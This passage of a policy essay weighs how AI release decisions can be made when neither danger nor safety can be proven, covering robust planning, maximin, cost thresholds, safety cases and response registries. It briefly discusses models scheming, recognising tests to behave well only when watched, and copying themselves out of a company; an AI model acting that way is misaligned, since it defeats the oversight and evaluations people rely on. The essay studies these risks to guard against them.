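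Planning methods would be hard to compare in practice. Plans last for decades, no other river can serve as a control for the Colorado, and organisations that try new methods may be better run to begin with. Simulations are a poor substitute because analysts usually judge a robust plan on the same simulated futures they designed it to do well in. Researchers could take past decisions, give separate teams only the information available at the time, have each team use a different method, and score their plans against later events. The results would depend on which decisions the researchers chose, but they would be better evidence than anything now available.

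One disadvantage of calling a plan robust is that the claim is much harder to refute than a numerical estimate, because it doesn't predict how often the plan will fail. NASA managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per flight, and two losses were enough to refute that figure.

### Missing futures and shared mistakes

Testing a plan against thousands of futures protects it only within the range analysts sampled. RAND helped Louisiana prepare its 2012 coastal protection plan, for which the state considered a sea-level rise of at most about 45 cm over 50 years. The lowest rise considered in the 2017 version was about 43 cm, so within five years nearly the whole original range had come to look too optimistic.

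The usual reply is that analysts should use wide ranges and revise plans often. Louisiana revised its plan before it had built most of the projects. Revising works when the danger grows slowly, but it protects less against a danger that arrives all at once.

A mistake in the simulation is harder to notice, because it affects every future. In the Colorado analysis, Castle and colleagues objected that the figures for the Upper Basin's future water use were 40% to 50% above its recent average. Varying the river's flow 400 times could not correct that. The bureau had also tested other demand figures separately. Castle and colleagues accepted that the effect on the main results in dry years did not look large, but the high figures still made every option look somewhat riskier.

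The figures came from a commission representing the Upper Basin states, which have an interest in showing that they will need more water. The Arizona Department of Water Resources (2026), which has the opposite interest, called the projections "flawed and biased". So the pressure that affected NASA's risk figures can also affect robust planning, through the simulation's assumptions.

### The cost of the analysis and the plan

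The bureau's planning took more resources than a small organisation has. From May to November 2023, it gave six training webinars so that states, tribes and others could follow its analysis. It also built a website where anyone could design and test rules for the reservoirs, and 791 people had registered by November 2025. For each of the 17 subjects it covered, from electricity to air quality, specialists needed three to six meetings to agree on what counted as acceptable. The bureau says this work also improved relations between agencies and produced new measures of performance. The Inland Empire agency in California went back to ordinary scenarios partly because it lacked the resources for robustness planning.

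Robust plans can also cost too much. The adaptive plans in the 2012 study still spent too much in the wettest futures and too little in the driest. Bloom found that starting projects sooner led to fewer failures but higher possible costs, with no single best choice. Melbourne's large desalination plant, finished in December 2012 after a severe drought, delivered no water to the city until March 2017. A few wet years are not enough to tell whether an idle plant is a waste or reasonable insurance.

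RDM's practitioners reply that they show decision-makers what each plan costs and in which futures it fails, then leave the choice to them. They do not tell anyone to buy protection at any price. This answers the objection if the decision-makers have a limited budget and have to compare one protection with another, but the Pentagon's reviewers were not in that position.

### Which failures would carry over to AI?

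Shared mistakes would probably be worse for AI, because analysts have no long record like the river's to check their simulations against. In most of SaferAI's cyberattack scenarios, one language model played all five experts, so they might all have made the same mistake. A plan that worked in several rival models would be less vulnerable to such mistakes.

Failing to consider some possible futures would also be a serious problem for an AI developer. It can revise a plan in weeks, while Louisiana took five years, but the range of futures it considers may go out of date just as fast, and some of the harms it fears are irreversible. The price of the analysis matters less, because a company that spends billions of dollars on computing can afford a simulation and the staff to run it.

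AI companies could easily run into the Pentagon's difficulty. They could use the argument that "we must be ready for threats nobody has thought of" to justify almost any safeguard or delay, or equally to justify releasing a powerful model because defenders might need it. A developer that uses this argument should have to say what the protection would require, which futures it would help in, and what else the same effort could achieve.

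Whether findings need authority behind them would depend on who has to act. A company deciding about its own model can respond to a warning sign without anyone else's consent, like the manager in the Colorado simulation. For dangers that depend on the whole industry, developers are more like the seven states. Anthropic, for example, does not promise to adopt its industry-wide recommendations alone. A better simulation could show developers that they would all be safer if everyone slowed down, but each might still wait for the others.

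## How should a release be decided when neither danger nor safety can be shown?

A company can hold back its own model without anyone else's consent, but it needs a reason whether it holds the model back or releases it. When the evidence shows neither that the model is dangerous nor that it is safe, the outcome depends on whether holding it back requires proof of danger or releasing it requires proof of safety.

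### Presuming danger

Collman and colleagues want developers to prove safety, as the operator of a nuclear plant must. They say a company can legally run a plant only if it understands the plant well enough, and builds in enough backups, that it can often recover even from several unprecedented failures. They compare AI development to walking through a minefield, where a developer has to avoid the mines it can detect, get better at detecting them, and avoid those it cannot detect yet. In the frameworks they reviewed, which date from 2023 to March 2025, they found some provision for avoiding detectable dangers but almost none for avoiding those that cannot be detected yet.

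Their best argument is that nobody could learn from an AI failure that caused human extinction. Companies mass-produced cars for more than fifty years before anyone invented the three-point seat belt. Many people died because of the delay, but no crash could end civilisation, so people had time to learn. Collman and colleagues add that developers do more to correct false alarms than to catch missed dangers. OpenAI's 2023 framework, for example, let the company investigate and overrule an alarming result, but gave it no way to notice a dangerous ability that the tests had missed.

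A developer might never meet this burden, because it would have to show that everything it has not thought of adds up to little risk, and work on particular threats cannot show that. Collman and colleagues accept this consequence because they think catastrophe is very likely. Someone who thinks it much less likely would need another reason to accept a rule that might forbid every new model. Nuclear licensing has also been less strict than the comparison suggests, as the single-failure rule before Three Mile Island showed.

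### Preparing society instead

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the probabilities that usually support such a presumption. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability with past cases, a reliable theory or personal judgement. There are no past cases of human extinction from AI to supply a base rate. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a large asteroid impact from physics and thousands of observed small impacts, but AI has no accepted theory of this kind, so only judgement is left.

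Those judgements differ widely. In a months-long forecasting tournament in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The highest quarter of the experts gave 12% or more, at least a hundred times what the lowest quarter of the superforecasters gave.

Forecasters' track records also cannot show whether their estimates of rare dangers are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never gives a figure below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would score better. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate rare dangers for a whole career without anyone being able to tell.

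*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends giving probabilities because they let others check whose forecasts of AI progress are accurate. This check works for events that happen often enough, such as a model passing a particular test, but much less well for the catastrophe.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments restricting people's freedom based on numbers that officials cannot justify to the public, but they accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. So a developer may use its own guess about its model when deciding whether to release it, even if a government should not impose that guess on everyone.

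*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) recommends that governments pursue resilience, which means acting before harm occurs so that society can limit the damage and recover. It lists measures that would help whatever AI turns out to be like, including early warning systems, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and defences against known threats. For example, screening orders for synthetic DNA also helps against an attacker who never used AI.

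*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2026, restates the case that limits on releases need a stronger justification than most rules, because they address harm that nobody has demonstrated and burden toolmakers instead of attackers. It also argues that the limits help for only a few months, since models with published weights soon catch up.

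Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that a few months can still be valuable if defenders use them. The larger problem is building the resilience, which requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies. They concede that the US government is bad at this. A company that releases a model because hospitals could defend themselves relies on work that the hospitals may not have done.

Resilience also helps least against harm that nobody can recover from. The two sides disagree about the facts here. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that the true risk may be zero and research might show this. They expect organisations to try a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, so a badly behaved system would fail early. Evaluation awareness weakens that argument, because a model might behave well only while the stakes are low. Narayanan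 and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem and think advances in AI will also help people detect it.

### Comparing a model with its rivals

A third position is to estimate only the danger that one more model would add, rather than the total danger. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), evaluators should compare a model whose weights a company plans to publish with existing tools and with models whose weights companies keep private. A model that only repeats abilities people can already get cheaply adds little risk, so withholding it would protect hardly anyone and would deprive users of its benefits.

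This is also easier to study than total risk. Researchers could give two groups the existing models, give one of them the new model as well, and compare what each group achieves. But according to the framework, most evaluations still don't make this comparison systematically. A comparison can also go out of date when a competitor strengthens its safeguards, and it doesn't help with the most capable model in the world, which has no equal to serve as a baseline.

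Mengesha objects for a different reason to policies that let a developer weaken its safeguards when a rival lacks them. These policies are open and conditional, as he wants policies to be, but they relax a commitment without improving anyone's response to harm.

### When should the worst case decide?

People who presume danger often favour maximin, which compares options only by their worst outcomes. It is a strict form of the precautionary principle, the idea that a serious possible harm can justify protective action before anyone has proved it. A Lawfare article calls AI a prime example of a technology suited to this approach.

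The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is more sceptical. In *Maximin* (2020), he calls the rule generally "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" but describes four conditions that can make it attractive:

1. The worst outcomes are very bad and not improbable.
2. They are very improbable, but so bad that preventing them is still worth the cost on average.
3. The distribution has a fat tail, so that very bad outcomes are more likely than merely bad ones.
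4. Nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes.

Under the first two conditions, comparing expected costs and benefits would give the same answer as maximin. Maximin therefore matters mainly under the last two, and Sunstein warns that even then it can impose very high costs or rule out extraordinary gains.

*Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) examines the last condition using an argument by the philosopher John Rawls. Rawls thought maximin made most sense when the chooser had no reliable probabilities, cared little about gains beyond what the safe option guaranteed, and could hardly accept the worst outcomes of the other options. Stephen Gardiner based a precautionary principle on these conditions and added that the threat must be realistic.

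Sunstein doubts that people in real disputes often care so little about the gains. Gardiner had applied the argument to genetically modified crops, an example that Sunstein says now looks badly out of date. Sunstein suggests asking how much worse the worst outcome is than the others, and what we would give up to avoid it. Suppose one option could yield anything from −5 to 10 and another from −6 to 15. Maximin favours the first. Even without probabilities, we can see that this choice is foolish if the difference between −5 and −6 is trivial, but sensible if it is a matter of life and death.

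The gains from releasing a whole frontier model are usually too large for Rawls's second condition to hold, but it may hold for one part of a release. The biology filters that Anthropic and OpenAI introduced in 2025 took almost nothing away from most users, so the companies could justify them without knowing how likely an attack was. Before deciding about the model as a whole, a developer could ask how much would be lost by withholding each feature, or by not publishing the weights.

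In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein also objects that precaution against every risk would forbid "every imaginable step, including no step at all". For instance, holding back a model that finds software flaws might leave hospitals exposed to attackers who have a similar model.

### The price of each mistake

*The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) argues that moderate forms of the two principles are compatible. Both can take into account the harm from blocking a safe technology as well as the harm from allowing a dangerous one.

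A simple calculation shows how those costs affect the burden of proof. Let *p* be the chance that a model is dangerous, *B* the cost of blocking a safe model and *R* the cost of releasing a dangerous one. Blocking costs (1 − *p*)*B* on average and releasing costs *pR*, so blocking is better if

*p* > *B* / (*B* + *R*)

If releasing a dangerous model would be 99 times as bad as blocking a safe one, the company should block the model when the chance that it is dangerous exceeds 1%. If it would be 999 times as bad, the threshold is 0.1%. Two people who put the chance at 0.4% and 3% would disagree about release in the first case, but both would block the model in the second. Much of the dispute about who has to prove what is therefore about how bad each mistake would be.

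False alarms also do harm later. Mengesha notes that they damage credibility and create pressure to relax the rules, while missed dangers let harm build up unseen. Karnofsky had a similar worry about one company stopping while others continued.

Delay is a middle course, but it has drawbacks too. Sunstein points out that regulators who lack data have a reason to wait, but the same lack of data prevents them from calculating what they would lose by waiting. Waiting helps only if someone uses the time to learn or prepare. In an invented example, postponing a release for three months costs $300 million in lost benefits, and a trial in those months has a 2% chance of revealing a danger that would otherwise do $20 billion of damage. The delay prevents $400 million of damage on average, so the company should wait. If a rival's release would cause two-thirds of the damage anyway, the delay prevents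 only about $133 million on average, which is less than it costs.

### Safety cases that list their own weaknesses

A company that cannot prove its model is safe can at least write down why it believes the model is safe and what would show that belief to be wrong. In a safety case, a defeater is a reason a step in the argument might fail.

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) used the example of RobotCorp, an invented company whose robots work beside people and whose chief executive wants to use a coding agent based on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5. They studied the risk of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims. They began with a real safety case in which Google DeepMind argued that the model lacked the stealth and the awareness of its situation to cause severe harm this way.

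The team listed eighteen defeaters for RobotCorp's version and had disposed of only one by the end. These are five of the others:

| Why the argument might fail | How serious the team considered it |
|---|---|
| The agent may act faster than people can respond | High |
| The claims about stealth and awareness rely on the same kind of test | High |
| The model may recognise a test and change its behaviour | High for claims about its abilities, but irrelevant to the controls |
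| Using the agent may change how employees behave in unforeseeable ways | High, and more evidence would not settle it |
| Nobody has explained the target of a 1 in 10,000 risk | Moderate |

Such a list is useful where no test exists, because a reader can see which doubts the company knows about and which claims would fail together. It also gives staff something to watch for after a release. But nobody has a rule for how many open defeaters are too many, and a company could list dozens and still release the model.

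A safety case can also look convincing because its writers left out awkward facts. Barrett and colleagues call this "pathological coherence", and suggest asking whether an argument holds together only because someone drew the system's boundary too tightly. That question would have applied to Anthropic's February Risk Report, which left out the contractor platforms.

General-purpose models make the boundary especially hard to draw, because a safety case covers a stated use but people can use one model for almost anything. Ziosi and colleagues find that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

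### Does the person deciding understand the argument?

A good safety case offers little protection if the executive who approves it doesn't understand it. Companies decide under time pressure, and AI now helps write some of the documents, which may read well even if nobody has thought them through. Barrett and colleagues therefore propose that decision-makers show that they understand the safety case before they decide.

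Specialists first explain in writing why the available understanding is good enough for the decision. They identify the argument's simplifications and explain why each is close enough to the truth. They also compare the argument with work in other fields and explain any surprising differences.

The decision-maker then writes a personal statement covering the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision itself, and why this is the right decision to be considering. For each, they should be able to explain the reasoning, predict the effects of a change, find weaknesses and say what would have to be revised. They might have to defend the safety case without help from AI, or find the flaw in a plausible machine-written argument. In one exercise, they imagine that the decision has proved unsafe six months later and say what they misjudged.

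They also record what they do not understand and whether the decision depends on it. If it does, they must learn more, justify relying on someone who does understand it, or decline to decide.

A team of four tried the method on RobotCorp over twelve weeks. They found that the company could not rely on Google DeepMind's safety case, because the case assumed Google's own oversight, which customers do not receive with the model. The safety case also concerned harms that reviewers took to mean more than $1 billion, whereas RobotCorp wanted to keep losses below $10 million. The team then changed RobotCorp's question from whether to deploy the agent to whether to invest in better controls and gather evidence for a later decision.

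Comparing the case with British guidance on insider threats revealed further gaps. The team had not considered that the agent might influence employees or help a malicious person reach systems and data.

The second trial used *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building superintelligent AI with current methods would cause human extinction. The team divided the argument into four claims: current methods can produce such an AI, it would not value human survival, it would overpower human control, and the first failure would be final. The case for the book's proposed treaty depends on two more claims: that a treaty is the best response and that countries need it now. Barrett and colleagues found that the book argues for these two much less fully.

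The trials show that people can apply the method and that it can expose gaps, but not that it improves decisions. RobotCorp is fictional, and nobody had gathered evidence that its new controls would work. The team designed the tests for decision-makers but did not give them to anyone, and it wrote no personal statement for the second trial. One of the method's developers supported the team, and the trials did not compare the method with an ordinary safety review. A decision-maker could also fully understand an argument and still accept its mistakes.

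According to the RobotCorp papers, if no evaluation can ever be adequate, RobotCorp might keep making interim decisions until it has to choose "under enduring uncertainty about the safety". The same worry applies to every developer.

### Agreeing on responses beforehand

Mengesha's registry would collect plans for responding if a release decision turns out to be wrong. A public authority would run it, and an independent panel with rotating members would choose the scenarios to plan for. In one scenario, a model copies itself out of a company but fails to improve itself, so nobody is sure how dangerous it is. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what signal would make them act, what they would do, and what resources they had set aside. The authority would then look for gaps and conflicts between the plans.

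A company with a good plan could get lighter regulation, government contracts or access to public computing power. It might also post a bond and lose the money if it failed to act when the signal it had chosen appeared.

The registry needs neither a test nor an agreed probability, because people can say what they would do in a scenario without agreeing on how likely it is. Participants would also learn from it what to expect of each other. Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation in which people stopped investing in prevention when they did not know where the danger threshold was, even though they wanted to cooperate. A developer could also use the filings to check its safety argument before a release. If the argument assumes that cloud providers will shut down stolen copies, and the filings show that none of them has a plan to do so, the argument has a gap.

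Mengesha offers precedents from other fields, such as the rules that require countries to report disease outbreaks within a set time, but nobody has run a registry like this for AI. He thinks organisations might file impressive plans they cannot or will not carry out, or treat a filed plan as sufficient preparation. Companies might also press the panel to leave out inconvenient scenarios. Unannounced drills would expose some empty plans, but they would not help with a scenario the panel never considered.

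### Reviewers who can see the evidence

Companies write most of these documents about themselves, so someone else has to compare them with the underlying records. Redactions can hide how close a judgement was, as they did for the judgement about the acceleration of research in Anthropic's August report.

Even when no test exists, reviewers can check whether an argument omits incidents, failed experiments or disagreement among staff. To do this, they need to choose which records to examine rather than rely on the company's selection. They also need to finish their review before the release decision, which Anthropic's policy does not require, and to say publicly whether the redacted material would change a reader's conclusion.

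Collman and colleagues would go further and involve auditors and regulators with the power to halt dangerous work until the developer fixes the problem. A veto would give criticism force, but it would not settle who bears the burden of proof, because a reviewer who found the evidence inconclusive would face the same choice as the company. Reviewers also cannot examine evidence that nobody recorded, and they can become lenient if they depend on the company for future access.

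### An illustration: losing influence gradually

This case and its numbers are invented. Ten developers each have a tenth of the market for AI agents that do office work. One of them has built a better agent that can run most of a benefits office or a bank's lending department, and the agent has passed every safety test. Some staff worry about gradual disempowerment, the risk that people lose the ability to take decisions back once enough institutions have handed them to AI.

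The company first tries a numerical threshold. It will not release a model that adds more than 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a permanent loss of human influence. Its experts guess that this chance is 5% if the whole industry continues, and they assume it is proportional to the total use of such agents. If the company withdrew, its rivals would pick up nine-tenths of its business, so total use would fall by only 1%. The release therefore adds 0.05 percentage points, which is below the threshold.

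All ten companies can make the same calculation and release their agents, although the total risk is fifty times the limit. Their ten contributions add up to 0.5 points, so no company is responsible for the remaining nine-tenths of the risk. The 5% is a guess, but the same gap would appear with any other figure. A limit on this kind of harm has to apply to the whole industry.

The staff can do a robustness analysis without the 5%. They vary the share of important decisions that institutions hand to AI, and the share of those decisions that the institutions could not take back within a year because their experienced people had left. They count a future as a failure if more than 25% of all important decisions could not be taken back within that time.

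| Decisions handed to AI | 10% beyond recovery | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | 6% | 10% | 14% | 18% |
| 40% | 4% | 12% | 20% | **28%** | **36%** |
| 60% | 6% | 18% | **30%** | **42%** | **54%** |
| 80% | 8% | 24% | **40%** | **56%** | **72%** |
| 100% | 10% | **30%** | **50%** | **70%** | **90%** |

Twelve of the 25 futures fail, shown in bold. Nine of them have at least 60% of decisions handed over and at least half of those beyond recovery. The staff then test four responses:

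| Response | Failures |
|---|---|
| Release with no conditions | 12 |
| This company holds its agent back | 12 |
| This company's customers must be able to take back 70% of the decisions they hand over | 12 |
| The law requires the same of every institution | 4 |

Holding back prevents no failures because rivals replace most of the lost use. The contract terms don't work either, even if no customer leaves for a less demanding supplier, because they cover only a tenth of the market. The law works much better because it applies to the institutions that give up the decisions. The 25% limit is arbitrary, and real institutions are far more complicated than two percentages, but the comparison between one company and the whole market would hold for many other numbers.

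Barrett and colleagues demand that decision-makers justify the question they are deciding, which would be useful here. An executive who had to explain why the question was whether to release or hold back might notice that neither choice affects the danger much.

An adaptive plan would determine when to act. Each year, a regulator could require a sample of institutions to run one department without AI for a week, to estimate what share of decisions are beyond recovery. Suppose that share is now 5% and rises by two percentage points a year, and that passing a law and retraining staff would take four years. To keep the share from exceeding 25%, the government would have to start by the time it reaches 17%. If the share rises by six points a year instead, the government should have started at 1% and is already late.

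The developer cannot run those drills, but it can report which kinds of decisions its customers are handing over to the agent. It can also design the agent so that staff can overrule it and people can understand its records. These measures are easy to justify without an estimate of how likely the harm is, because they cost little.

A release decision would matter more if one company dominated the market. If it had 60% of the business and rivals could replace only half of that, holding back would cut total use by 30% and reduce the failures from twelve to nine, still more than double the number under the law. Restricting powerful AI to fewer companies could also make things worse by concentrating power, as Narayanan and Kapoor rightly argue. They consider gradual social harms very serious but unlikely to threaten human existence. A government could adopt the drills and the right to overrule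 an agent without deciding whether that view is correct.
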